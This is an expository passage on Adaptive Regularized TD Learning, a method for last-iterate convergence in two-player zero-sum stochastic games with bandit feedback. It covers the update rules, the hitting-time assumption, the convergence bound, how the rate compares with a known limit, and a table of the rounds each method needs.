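### Adaptive Regularized TD Learning

A stochastic game adds the problem that local games change while the players are learning them. Cai and colleagues' method uses each state's value estimate both to average out noise, which requires fast updates, and to define the local games, which should change slowly. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, uses a separate estimate for each purpose.

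The method, published in October 2026, is called Adaptive Regularized TD Learning, or ARTD. "TD" stands for temporal difference, the difference between an estimate and the target formed from the next payoff and state. For each state, a player keeps its strategy, a value w that defines the local games, and a fast average z of recent targets. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After a payoff r and a move from s to s′, the target is

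Y = (1 − γ) r + γ w(s′)

The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 too. Play then proceeds in stages called covers:

1. The players keep every w fixed until they have taken an action in every state at least once.
2. On each visit to a state during the cover, a player updates its strategy there with a log-barrier step, using the difference between Y and w(s) as the payoff. It keeps all its probabilities above a small minimum.
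3. It also moves z(s) a fraction κ of the way towards Y.
4. At the end of the cover, it moves each w(s) towards z(s) by β times their difference, counting any difference larger than τ as τ.
5. It lowers τ slightly, and by less if some z is still far from its w.

Here τ is the strength of the log-barrier penalty. Suppose w is 0.50, z is 0.58, τ is 0.02 and β is 0.001. The difference between z and w is 0.08, but the player clips it to 0.02 and raises w by 0.00002. Clipping limits how far any local game can shift between covers, however wrong the values still are. Waiting for a complete cover ensures that a rarely visited state gets at least one strategy update before its game changes again.

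Once τ is small, κ is proportional to τ², the step size for strategies to τ³, and β to τ⁴, so the fast averages can follow the strategies and the strategies can follow the values. Each cover reduces τ by a fraction of about β, so each halving of τ takes about 16 times as many covers as the one before. After t rounds, τ is therefore of order t^(−1/4), and the Nash gap is at most of the same order, apart from logarithms.

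Both players compute the same w and z, because they see the same states and each can work out the other's payoff from its own. This prevents a mismatch between the players' values, which is a central difficulty for decentralised Q-learning. But the players have to know that the game is zero-sum, know how many actions the opponent has and start from the same estimates, none of which Sayin and colleagues' "radically uncoupled" players have to do.

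### The hitting-time assumption

The guarantee requires a finite bound L on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever stationary strategies the players use. Cai and colleagues' result for stochastic games has the same condition. Neither method needs the value of L, whereas Wei and colleagues' method does.

This condition is strong because it must hold whatever stationary strategies the players use. If any pair of strategies keeps play from ever reaching some state, no finite L exists, even if sensible players would never use that pair. Littman's soccer game fails this condition too, but a game with random restarts satisfies it. For example, if each round has a 10% chance of sending play to one of ten states at random, play reaches any one of those states within 100 rounds on average.

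Under this assumption, Zhang proves that, when both players use ARTD, the gap is at most of order

(A + B) (L + 1)^(1/4) / [ (1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4) ]

apart from logarithms, where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. The bound holds with high probability in all rounds at once and from every starting state. A player using ARTD also approaches a best response if its opponent's strategy converges.

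### Does the rate match the limit?

A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so Fiegel and colleagues' difficult games are among those that ARTD has to solve. Their theorem concerns the mean-square gap, whereas Zhang's guarantee concerns all rounds with high probability. The second implies the first here. ARTD's bound holds for every failure probability without the player having to choose one, and it grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. Allowing a failure probability of 1/t in round t therefore adds at most order 1/t to the mean-square gap, and its root still falls as t^(−1/4), apart from logarithms. (The April 2026 algorithm takes the failure probability as a setting, so its guarantee doesn't convert in this way.)

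The exponents therefore agree for the same kind of convergence. One discrepancy remains, because the limit assumes that column ignores its own past draws, and ARTD doesn't satisfy that assumption. Column could use this exception to beat the limit only by communicating those draws through its later play, which none of these methods is designed to do.

The proven limit for the expected gap alone is t^(−1/3), so there may be room for improvement. The known method that reaches this rate in matrix games needs a shared random number.

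### Rounds needed for a gap of 0.01

The exponents look similar on paper but lead to very different training times. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Game | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average play of low-regret learners | Matrix | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Hait and colleagues, with the opponent's actions observed | Matrix | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Fiegel and colleagues' log-barrier method | Matrix | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
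| ARTD | Stochastic | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Cai and colleagues | Matrix | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| Wei and colleagues' optimistic gradients | Stochastic | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| Cai and colleagues | Stochastic | nearly t^(−1/9) | 10¹⁸ |

At a million rounds per second, 10⁸ rounds take under two minutes, 10¹⁶ take about 317 years and 10¹⁸ take about 32,000 years. Smoothed best responses have a bound of ε⁻⁸, which puts them among the methods that need 10¹⁶ rounds. V-learning's bound for the strategy it assembles from its history grows only as ε⁻², like the bounds in the first two rows.

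Rows two and three show that in a matrix game, not seeing the opponent's actions squares the number of rounds a player needs for its current strategy to converge. If only the player's average strategy has to converge, the exponent is the same whether or not the player sees those actions.

Constants can matter as much as exponents. In a game with two actions per player, an L of 10 and a discount of 0.5, the known factors in ARTD's bound multiply the 10⁸ rounds by about 1.4 million. At a discount of 0.9, the multiplier is about 3 trillion. These figures exclude the logarithms and a universal constant that Zhang doesn't specify, and the paper reports no experiments that might show how loose the bound is.

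ARTD also doesn't solve the problem of averaging networks, even though it doesn't need to average past strategies. It stores its strategies and values in tables, and updates the values only after visiting every state. In a game large enough to need a neural network, it might never visit every state, and so might never update the values.
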